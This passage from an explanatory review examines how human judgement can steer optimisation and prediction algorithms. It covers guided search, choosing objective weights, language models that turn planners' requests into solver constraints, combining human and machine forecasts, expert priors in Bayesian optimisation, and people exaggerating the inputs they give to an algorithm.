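The computer alone matched the average score of guided search after about 20 minutes on both tasks. On the crossing task, guided search still won more often than it lost at that point, but its losses were larger than its wins. Compared with 150 minutes of unguided search, it won by an average of 2.3 crossings and lost by an average of 6.9. This may be because a person who locks the wrong part of a diagram in place can keep the search from finding a much better arrangement.

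In a second experiment, experienced users, including some of the researchers, tried to improve plans that the algorithm had already worked on for five hours. Half an hour of guidance improved the delivery and factory-scheduling plans slightly more than ten further hours of unguided search did. On larger crossing diagrams, the ten hours of unguided search did slightly better, averaging 250.8 crossings against 251.1 with guidance. The experiment had only 18 trials.

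The clearest gains came from packing rectangles into a strip of fixed width so that they take up as little length as possible. An automatic method first ran for two hours on each of 15 problems. One person per problem then tried to get 1 per cent closer to the optimum, which took about 15 minutes on average and never more than 30. Klau and colleagues explain that people can see which regions are already tightly packed, freeze them, and let the algorithm rework the rest. The users had the advantage of knowing the score they had to reach, but the algorithm had failed to reach it in two hours. People found it much harder to guide a protein-folding task, perhaps because its geometry is unintuitive.

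*Investigating Human-Computer Optimization* (Scott, Lesh and Klau, 2001) examined which parts of steering a search people do well. Three experienced users worked on delivery schedules for several trucks. When the users chose where to search, the algorithm did better than an unrestricted search for the first 30 to 40 seconds, but after two minutes it was still ahead for only one of them. The users were good at judging when to stop. On average they halted the search after just under a minute, when it had made 74 to 81 per cent of the improvement available in two minutes. Always stopping at 60 seconds would have achieved 68 per cent.

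The users were poor at picking individual customers to reassign to improve the schedule. About 15 per cent of their choices were right, compared with 11 per cent for random picks, and one user did worse than random. These figures are rough because there were so few users, but they suggest that an operator should choose which region to focus on and for how long, and leave the individual moves to the algorithm.

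### What faster computers change

The 2002 tests used unoptimised code on 1,000-megahertz PCs. A machine sixty times as fast would do an hour of that unguided search in a minute. Guided search would speed up too, so it is unclear whether the human advantage would survive, and Klau and colleagues left the question open.

The results from Scott and her colleagues suggest that a faster computer would reduce the benefit of human guidance. People's choice of region helped most in the first 30 to 40 seconds and helped less as the search went on. A faster computer completes that early part of the search almost at once, while the person still needs just as long to study the plan. However, an operator with a faster computer can test many more ideas in ten minutes, and very large problems may still be too much for the algorithm alone.

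Better algorithms leave operators less opportunity to improve results by guiding the search, since nobody can improve the score of a plan that a solver has proved optimal. By 2000, another researcher had already computed optimal solutions to the smaller crossing diagrams, and these solutions averaged 33.1 crossings. Standard methods designed for such diagrams reached 36.6, and unguided tabu search reached 37.9 in five minutes.

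An earlier test on truck routes also shows how much the result depends on the algorithm. Human guidance brought a weak algorithm up to the level of the strongest ones, but not beyond it. With 90 minutes of computing and 90 minutes of guidance, a simple search averaged 11.88 vehicles to serve all the customers, compared with 12.06 after running alone for 20 hours. The guided result equalled the best average any single algorithm had achieved by 1999, but the best solutions then known, collected from all methods, averaged 11.5.

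All these tests scored plans by the formula the algorithm was already using. They therefore measured how much people helped with searching, which faster computers can increasingly do instead, but not the value of knowing about the fuel truck. Klau and colleagues argue that interaction can matter more than efficiency when the objective function is "impoverished", because the best-scoring plan may then not be the best plan.

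### How one weight can reverse a decision

Suppose the single fuel truck can refuel the diverted aircraft according to one of three schedules. The software adds up the minutes of delay and a penalty, w, for each passenger who misses a connection, then picks the lowest total:

- Score = minutes of delay + w × missed connections

| Schedule | Delay | Missed connections | Score if w = 5 | Score if w = 15 |
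|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 10 | **250** | 350 |
| B | 260 | 4 | 280 | **320** |
| C | 235 | 8 | 275 | 355 |

The software picks A at a weight of 5 and B at a weight of 15, although nothing about the aircraft, the truck or the passengers has changed. B adds 60 minutes compared with A but saves six connections, so the choice switches at a weight of 10, where one missed connection counts as much as ten minutes.

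No weight makes the software choose C, because C beats A only if w is above 17.5 and beats B only if w is below 6.25. A controller who thinks C is a sensible compromise would therefore never see it by adjusting the weight, but could get it by setting a constraint. If the controller allows at most eight missed connections and asks for the least delay, the software rules out A and picks C over B.

Weights also mean little to someone who doesn't know what they multiply. If the software measured delay in hours, a weight of 5 on missed connections would make each one count as much as five hours of delay. Most controllers can say that too many passengers are missing connections, but few could name the right weight without trying several and looking at the resulting plans.

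### Do people do better when they can set the weights?

*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) tested reweighting under time pressure. In a simulation, 30 people each supervised four uncrewed vehicles that searched an area, tracked what they found and destroyed hostile targets if the operator approved. An automated planner proposed schedules, which the operator could accept, reject or modify.

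The planner could prioritise covering the area, carrying out searches the operator had requested, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Operators could only switch each priority on or off, which prevented anchoring on a starting number. Each priority had a weight of 1.0 when on and 0.05 when off, except for destroying targets, which had a weight of 0 when off so that the planner would not schedule an attack without the operator's permission.

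Ten people used a fixed formula, ten could switch on one priority at a time, and ten could switch on any combination. Everyone completed two 20-minute missions, and in one of them the orders changed every five minutes, for example from searching for targets to tracking them closely.

The three groups did not differ significantly in the area they covered, the targets they found, the time they spent tracking them or the number of hostile targets they destroyed. With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

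People who could combine priorities had better situation awareness. They were more likely than the fixed-formula group to relabel unidentified targets correctly when new intelligence arrived (p = 0.003). They also answered more questions about the mission correctly, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Clare and colleagues think that managing the goals kept these operators more involved. It did not measurably add to their workload.

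Limiting operators to one priority at a time had mixed effects. These operators found the most targets in the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, when searching was the main task. But they changed priorities 28 times per mission on average, against 12 times for people who could combine them. Three of the ten also destroyed a hostile target while their orders forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. If the interface made no difference, all three would fall in the same group about 9 per cent of the time, so this could be chance. Clare and colleagues suspect that the constant switching left more room for mistakes. A designer could prevent this mistake by making the ban on attacks a constraint that stays in force whatever the priorities.

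People who could combine priorities rated their own performance and confidence highest, although their results were no better overall. They were not significantly more satisfied with the plans, and one complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

The experiment can't show whether the operators' judgement was needed. A program that switched the weights whenever the orders changed might have done as well. Clare and colleagues acknowledge that the operators may have just set better weights than the original designers did, and a designer could copy those weights in the next version.

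### Whose objective counted?

Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study by Forest and colleagues in which six people planned missions for several uncrewed aircraft. Some interfaces let them change the weights on five factors: target value, risk, share of missiles used, distance and time. They were told to aim for high target value and a short mission. By those two measures, the best plans came from an interface with fixed weights, which could be read as showing that people do worse when they control the weights. Yet the participants rated the interface that gave them the most control highest, and trusted its plans more.

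In interviews afterwards, participants said they had decided for themselves how much risk to accept. Suppose a planner skips a valuable target because the route passes an air-defence site. The researchers' measure includes the lost target value but not the lower risk, so it would show a loss even though the plan may be better by the planner's own objective.

The planners may still have been wrong, either because they were too cautious or because they ignored a reasonable instruction. To learn whether people's weights are better, an experimenter would have to score the consequences that matter, including any aircraft lost, or have participants agree on a risk limit before they start. With only six people, even the direction of the result is uncertain.

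Reweighting also lets an operator change the goal without anyone else noticing. A controller who doubles the weight on fuel is also making a decision about passengers' time, and that decision may belong to the airline or the airport. If no law or employer has set the goal, a record of who changed which weight would at least show later whether a disappointing plan came from a poor search or a different goal.

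### From a request to a constraint

Language models offer a way to steer without knowing about weights or mobilities. Most of the recent systems follow the same chain:

1. The planner types a request, such as "keep the small airport quiet, it has only one fuel truck".
2. A language model translates the request into constraints, weights or search settings, often as program code.
3. A conventional algorithm searches for the best plan under those settings.
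4. The planner looks at the plan and makes another request if something is wrong.

*Multi-Level Natural Language Interaction for Eliciting Implicit Preferences in Interactive Vehicle Routing* (Chen and Ma, 2026) uses this chain to restrict the search. In its example, three vehicles clean 156 stretches of road. A table holds the probability that the algorithm will try each stretch with each vehicle, and normally a stretch has a 95 per cent chance of staying with its current vehicle. A planner writes that the northern region "looks chaotic" and asks for vehicle 2 to cover it. The model identifies 32 stretches in the north and assigns them all to vehicle 2, which moves 11 of them from other vehicles. The planner would otherwise have had to find and reassign each of the 11 by hand.

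The resulting plan took 13.28 hours of work, almost the same as the original 13.24, and cut the gap between the busiest and least busy vehicle from 3.05 hours to 1.22. The planner's request may not have caused this improvement in balance. When the planner asked only for two stretches to go to a vehicle with deep-cleaning equipment, the chosen plan had less total work and better balance than the original. Further searching might therefore have improved the original plan without any request. Chen and Ma designed these examples themselves and have not yet tested the system with planners or measured how often the model misinterprets their requests.

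Other systems change the objective function. *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) keeps an organisation's existing objective and has a language model write a bonus to add to it. In the paper's example, a health programme can telephone only some of its patients, and its manager wants to favour older patients "slightly more". Because "slightly" doesn't specify an amount, the system tries a bonus, solves the problem, compares the result with the previous round and revises the bonus. In the paper's illustration, one round lowers the programme's score on its original objective from 82.4 to 80.7 and raises coverage of the favoured group from 22 to 27.5 per cent.

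This spares the manager from choosing a weight, but somebody still has to decide whether 5.5 points of coverage are worth a loss of 1.7. The method also relies on a theorem that every best possible trade-off ranks first under some weight. The theorem holds when options blend smoothly into one another but fails for a short list of separate plans, as schedule C shows.

### Requests that no plan can satisfy

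Planners sometimes make requests that can't all be met at once. In *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability*, Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026) handle this by having a language model separate hard constraints, which every plan must obey, from soft ones, which carry a penalty if broken. An exact solver then finds the plan with the smallest total penalty.

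In their example, six jobs share one machine. The user wants job 1 to start immediately, but two other jobs have to come before it. If both requirements were hard constraints, the solver would find no schedule. With the start time as a soft constraint, the solver accepts a penalty for starting job 1 late and returns a schedule that meets all the other deadlines. Clare and colleagues describe a similar approach in an older scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite network. When no schedule could satisfy every request, the scheduler proposed one that broke some rules, and the user decided whether to accept or change it.

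A request can also fall outside the kind of problem the solver was built for. Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) give an example in *LAPPI*, a system that plans sightseeing trips. Its solver chooses which sights to visit and in what order, within a total time limit. If a user asks for an early lunch, the solver would need the time of day at each stop, which its formula doesn't include. The user has no reason to expect this request to be harder than adding another museum. Kuroki and colleagues suggest that future versions should let the model write new constraints as needed, though this would also give it more chances to write incorrect ones.

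### Mistranslated requests

A mistranslated instruction is hard to notice because the solver still returns an optimal plan, but for a slightly different problem. "Keep the small airport quiet" could become a limit of three arrivals, a small penalty for each arrival, or a complete ban. The controller may not be able to tell from the map which version the software used.

Orvalho and colleagues measured how often such translations were right on 100 scheduling tasks for each model. They counted an answer as right only if it obeyed every rule and achieved the best possible score under a reference version of the problem.

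| Method | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Model reasons step by step to a schedule | 0% | 1% |
| Model writes ordinary code to find one | 9% | 14% |
| Model writes constraints for an exact solver | 41% | 44% |
| The same, after first writing a plan of the constraints | 56% | 59% |

The solver made a large difference, but even the best arrangement was wrong on more than 40 per cent of the tasks. Preferences caused most of the errors. Without them, the two models were right on 92 and 96 per cent of tasks, but with the hardest set of preferences they were right on only 20 and 36 per cent. Both models date from early 2026. Newer ones probably make fewer errors, but the solver will still guarantee the best answer only to the problem as the model wrote it down.

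Some errors come from what the planner leaves out. A request for the cheapest production plan might omit the cost of overtime, for example, and a model that needs the number may make one up. *SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026) finds every number in the generated code that doesn't appear in the request, varies each one to see how much the answer changes, and asks the user about those that seem to matter most. It then corrects the code and solves the problem again.

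They tested it on 1,723 textbook-style problems from which they had removed important numbers. After an average of 1.4 to 5.7 questions, depending on the dataset, the best achievable score matched that of the original problem in 27.0 to 87.6 per cent of cases. A matching score doesn't guarantee the same plan. The user was a program that always knew the exact answer, whereas a real planner might not know what an hour of unmet demand costs.

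Translation quality mattered more than the choice of questions. On the datasets where Sadeghi and colleagues tried a weaker translation model, agreement fell by 28 to 55 percentage points, while asking about the most influential numbers first brought no clear benefit. Asking questions can fill in a missing number but doesn't correct a mistranslated constraint. To correct one, the planner needs to see the translation before the solver runs, in a form such as "at most three arrivals at the small airport until 18:00".

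### What people have tested

Kuroki and colleagues are among the few to have tested such a chain with users. Twelve people each planned three one-day trips in cities they had never visited. For two trips they used versions of the new system, in which GPT-4 suggested sights, scored each from 0 to 10 according to the user's stated tastes and estimated how long a visit would take. An online map supplied walking times, and a solver chose the route. For the other trip they used ordinary tools, including Google Maps and ChatGPT.

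All 24 trips planned with the new system kept to the time limit, compared with eight of the 12 planned with ordinary tools. The solver enforces the limit automatically, so the new system's result was almost guaranteed. People found the system easier and more efficient, and felt more confident in the plans, but they did not rate them as significantly closer to their preferences. Those ratings are a better test of whether the model translated people's wishes well, though with only 12 people the study could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

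The same study compared the solver with GPT-4 planning the route itself from the same scores and times. The solver's routes included about 4.5 sights on average and GPT-4's about 3.1. GPT-4 is now a very old model, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about current models.

These users were tourists whose only deadline was the 20 minutes allowed for planning. A controller in a storm who knows that the small airport should take three aircraft can type a 3 into a box faster than anyone can write a sentence and check its translation. Written requests are more useful when a change affects many parts of a plan at once, like the 32 stretches of road, or when the operator can see that something is wrong but doesn't know which setting controls it. Chen and Ma plan to compare written requests with conventional controls on the same routing task.

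## How can a person's judgement enter a prediction or a learned model?

A designer can use a person's judgement in a prediction in four ways: combine it with the machine's using a formula, ask the person only for what the machine lacks, use it only on cases that the algorithm can't tell apart, or let the algorithm learn from the person's beliefs and past choices. Constraints and mobilities can steer an algorithm that is searching for a plan, but they can't steer a model that predicts how late a flight will be, because it has no plan to edit.

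All four leave the weighing to a formula instead of the person. Amin and colleagues give a reason to try this. They prove that the effect of AI advice on a person's decisions equals the value of the information it adds minus a penalty for using that information badly, so the advice can make decisions worse. A formula can reduce the penalty, but someone has to fit it to past cases, and people may change their answers once they know how it works.

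### Combining two finished judgements

The simplest formula is a weighted average:

- Combined estimate = w × person's estimate + (1 − w) × machine's estimate

If neither estimate is too high or too low on average, the best weight depends on the typical error of the person (σ_H), that of the machine (σ_M) and the correlation between their errors (ρ):

- w = (σ_M² − ρσ_Hσ_M) / (σ_H² + σ_M² − 2ρσ_Hσ_M)

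Suppose a controller's estimates of delay typically miss by 20 minutes and the software's by 15, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The controller's estimate gets a weight of 0.30 in the combined estimate, which typically misses by 13.6 minutes. If the correlation rises to 0.75, the weight drops to zero and the controller's estimate adds nothing. That happens whenever the correlation equals the smaller error divided by the larger, here 15/20.

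Averaging is harder when the person and the machine express their confidence differently. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) combined answers from people, who chose one label and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, with answers from programs, which gave a probability for every label. Their model assumes that both kinds of answer come from hidden numerical scores. It uses cases with known answers to estimate how strongly the people's scores correlate with the programs', then calculates the probability of each label. Peng and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to this method because it uses those cases.

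With two equally common answers, and a person who also gives a calibrated probability, a simplified version of the model becomes:

- Combined log-odds = [(1 − ρs) × person's log-odds + (1 − ρ/s) × machine's log-odds] / (1 − ρ²)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of "late" to the chance of "on time". The ratio s is the machine's skill divided by the person's, where skill is how far the scores for right labels exceed those for wrong ones, relative to the noise.

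Suppose the controller estimates an 80 per cent chance that a flight will be late (log-odds 1.39) and the software estimates 30 per cent (−0.85). If they are equally skilled and ρ is 0.33, the combined chance is 60 per cent, so the prediction is "late". If the software is twice as skilled, the combined chance falls to 43 per cent and the prediction becomes "on time". If both had estimated 80 per cent and were equally skilled, the combined chance would be 89 per cent, or 94 per cent if their errors were independent.

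### How large a gap in skill the combination tolerates

Steyvers and colleagues had 145 people sort 4,800 distorted photographs into 16 classes, such as bears and ovens. Five image-recognition networks did the same task, each at four levels of training on the distortions. The correlation was about 0.33 between a person and a network, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two different networks.

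Their standard for success differs from synergy. They compared a person paired with a network to two people and to two networks, which is the right comparison for someone choosing where to get a second opinion. If h is the person's skill and m the network's, the accuracy of each pair rises with r:

- Two people: r = h × √(2 / (1 + ρ_HH))
- Two networks: r = m × √(2 / (1 + ρ_MM))
- One of each: r = √((h² + m² − 2ρ_HM × hm) / (1 − ρ_HM²))

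At the correlations above, the mixed pair does best if the network's skill is between 0.79 and 1.39 times the person's. If a question has two possible answers and the person is right 75 per cent of the time, this range corresponds to a network that is right between 70 and 83 per cent of the time. If the person's errors and the network's were uncorrelated, the range would widen to between 63 and 95 per cent.

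In theory, synergy is possible with a much wider gap in accuracy, because an ideal combination in this model almost always does at least slightly better than its better member. But the gain soon becomes negligible as the gap widens. At a correlation of 0.33, adding a person who is right 75 per cent of the time raises a machine's accuracy from 85 to 86.3 per cent, while a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time gains less than a tenth of a percentage point.

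In the experiment, mixed pairs labelled the most distorted pictures correctly 63.6 per cent of the time when the formula used only their two labels, and 74.8 per cent when it also used both partners' confidence ratings and a correction for the labels each tended to mix up. The networks are old, so these accuracies are a poor guide to how current image models would perform. But it may still be true that a program somewhat less accurate than a person can give a better second opinion than another person, because it makes different mistakes.

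*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) extends the approach to language models. The approach requires that both partners are more accurate when they are more confident and that they don't make the same errors. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that a decision maker can guarantee an improvement if the AI's errors correlate negatively with their own, so that one tends to guess too high when the other guesses too low. This condition is demanding, since even the mixed pairs in the photograph experiment had positively correlated errors.

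### Asking only for what the machine lacks

A controller who forecasts a delay from scratch has to judge the traffic and the weather, which the software already judges more consistently, as well as a broken fuel truck that the software doesn't know about. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, propose asking people instead how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information that only they have. The paper calls this answer a private information adjustment.

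A simplified model shows why this can help. Suppose private information typically shifts a delay by 30 minutes, and the software makes no error with the data it has. The controller makes one random error in judging those data and another in judging the private information. A designer uses past cases to find the best correction for each kind of answer. The table gives the typical error that remains. Without the controller, it would be 30 minutes.

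| Controller's error on shared data | Controller's error on private information | Error left after a whole forecast | Error left after an adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 10 min | 21.8 min | 9.5 min |
| 30 min | 30 min | 24.5 min | 21.2 min |
| None | 10 min | 9.5 min | 9.5 min |

The adjustment helps most when people are inconsistent in how they handle the data that the software already uses. It helps less when they handle their private information inconsistently, and not at all when they handle the shared data perfectly. Ibrahim and colleagues proved this in their model, and their experiments with students and online workers supported it.

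Whole forecasts can still be worth collecting. *Is Expert Input Valuable?* (2019) predicted how long operations would take, and the best models combined physicians' forecasts with hospital data. But in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, eliciting people's own signals added almost nothing.

Unless prompted, people don't separate information only they have from information the algorithm also has. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) found in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using about the same weight every time. Suppose the software predicts sales of 100 for each of two products. A planner expects 160 for the first because a customer has just mentioned a large order, and 120 for the second for no particular reason. If the planner always splits the difference, they enter 130 and 110.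 The first number follows the software too closely, since the news of the order justifies an entry close to 160, and the second should have stayed at 100 because the planner had no useful information to add.

In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products while they could see an algorithm's predictions. Averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's raised their error by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, telling people which data the algorithm used reduced error by 25 per cent, even when they couldn't see how it used them. In a third, Balakrishnan and colleagues discouraged averaging and encouraged people to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, which reduced error by 34 per cent. The simplest improvement to the controller's screen may therefore be a note that the forecast covers traffic and weather but not ground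 equipment.

A person who has isolated the private information may still misjudge the size of its effect. According to the review of experiments in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), people make poor use of extra numerical data, especially when the relationship isn't linear. But business students in one experiment successfully used correct rumours about future movements and quickly recognised false ones. When a fact recurs, as promotions do, a designer could therefore ask the person only to report it and have a model estimate its effect from past cases. A shortage of fuel trucks may be too rare for that, in which case the only estimate available is the controller's guess.

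Judgement can also enter while the model trains. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, developed a method that does this by repeatedly weighting human judgement against the model's predictions. It was more accurate than four established methods, including letting people adjust the model's forecast and averaging the person's forecast with the model's. It did about as well as a fifth method, and better in some circumstances.

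### Using judgement where the algorithm sees no difference

The two approaches so far use the person's input on every case. Alur and colleagues use it only to separate cases that look alike to an algorithm. Their earlier audit of emergency doctors needed patients with matching records, and the newer method relaxes this. The designer first chooses a class of models, such as all small decision trees. A group of cases is indistinguishable if, for every model f in that class:

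- |Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α within the group

X stands for the recorded data, Y for the outcome and α for a small tolerance. The covariance measures how far predictions and outcomes rise and fall together, so inside such a group no model in the class has much left to contribute. The method then works as follows:

1. Divide past cases into indistinguishable groups. With a handful of models, cases that get similar predictions from all of them can form a group. With an infinite class, a training procedure builds one predictor that no model in the class can improve much, and cases with similar scores form a group.
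2. Within each group, fit a line that predicts the outcome from the person's judgement alone.
3. For a new case, find its group and use that group's line.

If the person's judgement has no linear relationship with the outcome in a group, the line is flat and the method ignores the person there. The guarantee for each group is:

- Average squared error with the person ≤ that of any model in the class − 4 × Cov(Y, person's judgement)² + 2α

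Suppose half the flights in a group are late, no model can distinguish them from the punctual ones, and the controller classifies 70 per cent of each kind correctly. The best model gives every flight a 50 per cent chance of being late, so its squared error is 0.25. The covariance between the controller's answers and the outcomes is 0.10, so the guaranteed gain is 4 × 0.10² = 0.04. The fitted line gives a 70 per cent chance of lateness when the controller says "late" and 30 per cent otherwise, which lowers the squared error by exactly that amount, to 0.21.

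Alur and colleagues tried this on 500 chest X-rays, which eight leading algorithms and three radiologists checked for a partly collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But in one group of 148 patients, every algorithm always reported the condition, while the radiologists could partly tell who had it.

The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the other 42 but missed 17 of the 106. Letting that radiologist decide would give 107 right answers, compared with 106 for the algorithms, which is too small a gain to justify handing over the cases. The radiologist's judgement is more useful as an input to a prediction. When this radiologist reported the condition, 79 per cent of patients had it, and when the radiologist did not, 49 per cent did. A hospital could use that difference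 to decide whom to examine further.

The comparison may make the radiologists look slightly better than they are, because the answer counted as correct was the majority view of five other radiologists, who may share their habits. But the three saw only the X-ray, whereas a doctor who has met the patient could also have private information.

In a second test, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. A predictor based on 33 features of each photograph was right 72.2 per cent of the time, and the best set of human participants 67.3 per cent. Yet people's guesses carried information about the outcome in every group of photographs that the predictor scored alike, so they could still have improved its predictions.

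A similar grouping can protect people who follow an algorithm selectively. Suppose one doctor ignores a risk score for patients with high blood pressure and another ignores it for patients over 65. The best score for the first doctor may not be the best for the second. Alur and colleagues prove that if the doctors' reasons for ignoring the score are simple, a single score can be nearly optimal for both, on the patients for whom each follows it. The guarantee becomes worthless for someone who hardly ever follows the score.

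Finding the groups is difficult for large, flexible models. The method also assumes that future cases resemble past ones and that predictions don't change outcomes. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) keeps the same definition of indistinguishable cases. A hospital that buys a stronger model has to form the groups again, since the new model may distinguish patients the old one could not.

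### Expert beliefs in a search with few trials

So far the person has judged cases one at a time. An expert may also have beliefs about where a good answer lies before any data exist. Suppose a battery maker wants the best combination of temperature, pressure and drying time, and each trial takes a week. Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding the best setting in few trials:

1. Fit a model to the trials so far. For each untried setting x, it gives a predicted result, μ(x), and an uncertainty, σ(x).
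2. Score each setting. One common score is μ(x) + κσ(x), which favours settings that look good or that nobody knows much about. A larger κ means more exploration.
3. Run the setting with the highest score, add the result and repeat.

An expert's belief can enter at the second step as a prior, π(x), which is larger where the expert expects the best setting to be. One way is to multiply a positive score by the prior, raised to a power that shrinks as the number of trials, n, grows:

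- New score = score(x) × π(x)^(β/n)

Suppose the engineer thinks setting A is four times as likely as setting B to be the best, while the algorithm scores B twice as high as A. If β is 10, the prior multiplies A's relative score by 4² = 16 after five trials, so the algorithm tries A before B. After 20 trials the factor is 4^0.5 = 2, and the two settings tie. After 100 trials it is 1.15, so the algorithm tries B first.

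Gradually reducing the expert's role is consistent with evidence from chip manufacturing. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) cites work by Kanarik and colleagues, in which expert knowledge sped up the early search but the algorithm alone was more efficient later. *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024) gives a possible reason. Experts often change one or two variables at a time, which is a sensible way to learn about a process but may slow the end of the search if several variables have to change together.

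Experts can also intervene without writing down a prior. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes letting them reject or replace the algorithm's proposal, either at every step or only when the model is very uncertain or rates several candidates about equally. *HapBO* (2026) does take priors, but in ordinary language, so an engineer doesn't have to turn a hunch into a probability distribution.

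A language model can take the expert's place too. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes that an existing method, ColaBO, accepts a preference only once, at the start. This suits a human expert with stable views, but it makes no use of a language model's ability to keep revising its advice as results arrive. In sheet-metal forming, *When AI Bends Metal* (Tarraf, Kassem-Manthey and colleagues, 2025) goes further and aims to replace the expert in the search, though the expert may still check the final design before the factory spends money on it.

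The algorithm can also choose what to try while a person carries out the trials. Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, asked 40 novice designers to tune how a virtual hand reaches for objects. Half chose their own settings, and half tried settings proposed by Bayesian optimisation. The second group explored more of the possible settings and reached designs with smaller errors in touching targets. They also reported less mental effort, but felt less creative and less in charge. Experienced designers might have gained less, since they have a better idea of which settings to try.

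### What "no harm" guarantees

An expert who is confident and wrong can send the search to the wrong place. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) limits the damage by treating the expert's opinion as less and less certain as the search goes on:

- Variance given to the expert's opinion at round t = σ_π² + γt²σ_S²

The expert's initial variance is σ_π², the model's is σ_S², and γ sets how fast the expert's influence fades. Suppose γ is 0.1, the expert and the model start equally uncertain, and the method weights each by the inverse of its variance, as is usual when combining estimates. The expert's weight then falls from one half at the start to 22 per cent at round five and 8 per cent at round ten.

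This leads to a "no-harm" guarantee that, in the long run, the search does at least as well as it would have without the expert, even if the expert deliberately gives the worst possible advice. The guarantee does not cover the early rounds, when the expert has the most influence. A battery maker limited to twelve trials could run most of them in the wrong region and have none left by the time the advice fades. A larger γ reduces that risk but also shortens the period in which good advice can help.

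*BO-Muse* (2023) protects the search from an expert's poor choices by reserving trials for the algorithm. In each round the expert chooses one setting, the algorithm chooses another, and both learn from the two results. The search approaches the best setting whatever the expert picks, provided the algorithm's model can represent the process, and it can do so faster if the expert searches as the theory assumes. At worst the expert wastes half the trials, a limit that is easier to interpret for a short search than a long-run guarantee.

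### Learning from an expert's choices

Many experts can make good schedules but can't explain how, so an algorithm can learn from their decisions instead. Matthew Gombolay and colleagues developed a method for this, apprenticeship scheduling, which turns each decision into a set of comparisons. If ten aircraft are waiting and the controller picks one to land next, the controller has implicitly preferred it to the other nine. For each pair, the method records how the two aircraft differ, for instance in remaining fuel and waiting time, and trains a model to predict which one the controller would prefer. To build a new schedule, the model compares all the waiting aircraft and picks the one it predicts the controller would be most likely to choose.

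A hundred such decisions provide 900 comparisons, so the method doesn't need huge records. But it learns the controller's bad habits along with the good ones, and it can't account for reasons that aren't in the data. If the controller held an aircraft back because of the fuel truck, the model may wrongly predict that controllers will hold back other aircraft of that type.

Gombolay and colleagues also used the learned schedule as a starting point for an exact solver, which then found optimal solutions to a weapon-assignment problem faster than it did alone. A good starting plan speeds up the search because the solver can discard every group of plans that can't beat it. Even if the starting plan is bad, the solver reaches the same answer, only more slowly, because it continues until it has proved that no plan scores better. This is a stronger guarantee than either Bayesian method offers for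 advice from a fallible expert, but it covers only the score, not goals that the objective function leaves out.

### When people exaggerate

Most of these methods assume that people enter honest reports. Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*. They showed 21 participants a curve while a Bayesian optimisation algorithm tried to find its highest point. The algorithm chose a position and prompted them to enter the curve's height there. Participants could see the true height but were free to enter any value, and they could also see the algorithm's current model of the curve.

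Many participants entered false heights. If the algorithm selected a low point close to the peak, a participant could report a high value to draw the search in that direction. The average distortion was 19.7 on a scale from 0 (an honest answer) to 100 (the largest distortion the screen allowed). The algorithm found higher points with these participants than with honest answers (p < 0.001), and its score rose faster (p = 0.031). Moderate distortion seemed to work best. Only two participants did worse than honest answers would have; one had misunderstood the task, and the other had sometimes answered at random.

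Steering helped here because the participants shared the algorithm's objective and already knew where the peak was. They could direct the search further left, for example, only by misreporting a height. An expert prior lets people specify where to search, which might have made the false answers unnecessary, but Colella and colleagues did not test this.

Their scoring also did not capture one harm of false answers, because it counted the true height of the best point found. A factory would run the setting with the best recorded result. Suppose an engineer enters a strength of 90 for a battery casing that measured 70, to make the algorithm explore similar settings. If the best of those settings gives a true strength of 85, the false 90 still ranks first, and the factory may produce the casing with a strength of 70.

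One person's exaggeration can also make a formula less accurate for others. Suppose a forecasting system gives planners' adjustments half weight because they have been too large in the past. A planner who wants to add 20 units learns to enter 40 and gets the right forecast. An honest colleague who enters 20 gets only 10. When the designer refits the formula, the first planner's record still seems to justify half weight. Estimating a separate weight for each planner would solve this, if each has made enough forecasts.

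The damage is worse when the person's goal differs from the system's. A sales manager who wants full shelves may report a large order that is only possible, and others then read the adjusted figure as a prediction when it partly reflects the manager's preference. Asking for private information makes this easier because the algorithm can't check it at the time. Someone can check it later by comparing each reported order with actual sales.

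Hiding the algorithm's workings would make exaggeration harder, but it would make helpful steering harder too. In a small pilot, Colella and colleagues found that participants were much less able to steer the algorithm when they couldn't see its estimates. Balakrishnan and colleagues' participants also made better predictions when they knew which data the algorithm used. A designer can keep the workings visible and still protect the data by giving people one field for their measurements and another for where they think the algorithm should search.

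## Does an operator who only approves still decide?

An operator who only approves a machine's proposals still makes the decision if they can recognise a bad proposal and reject it in time. In experiments, people have often approved proposals that contained planted errors.

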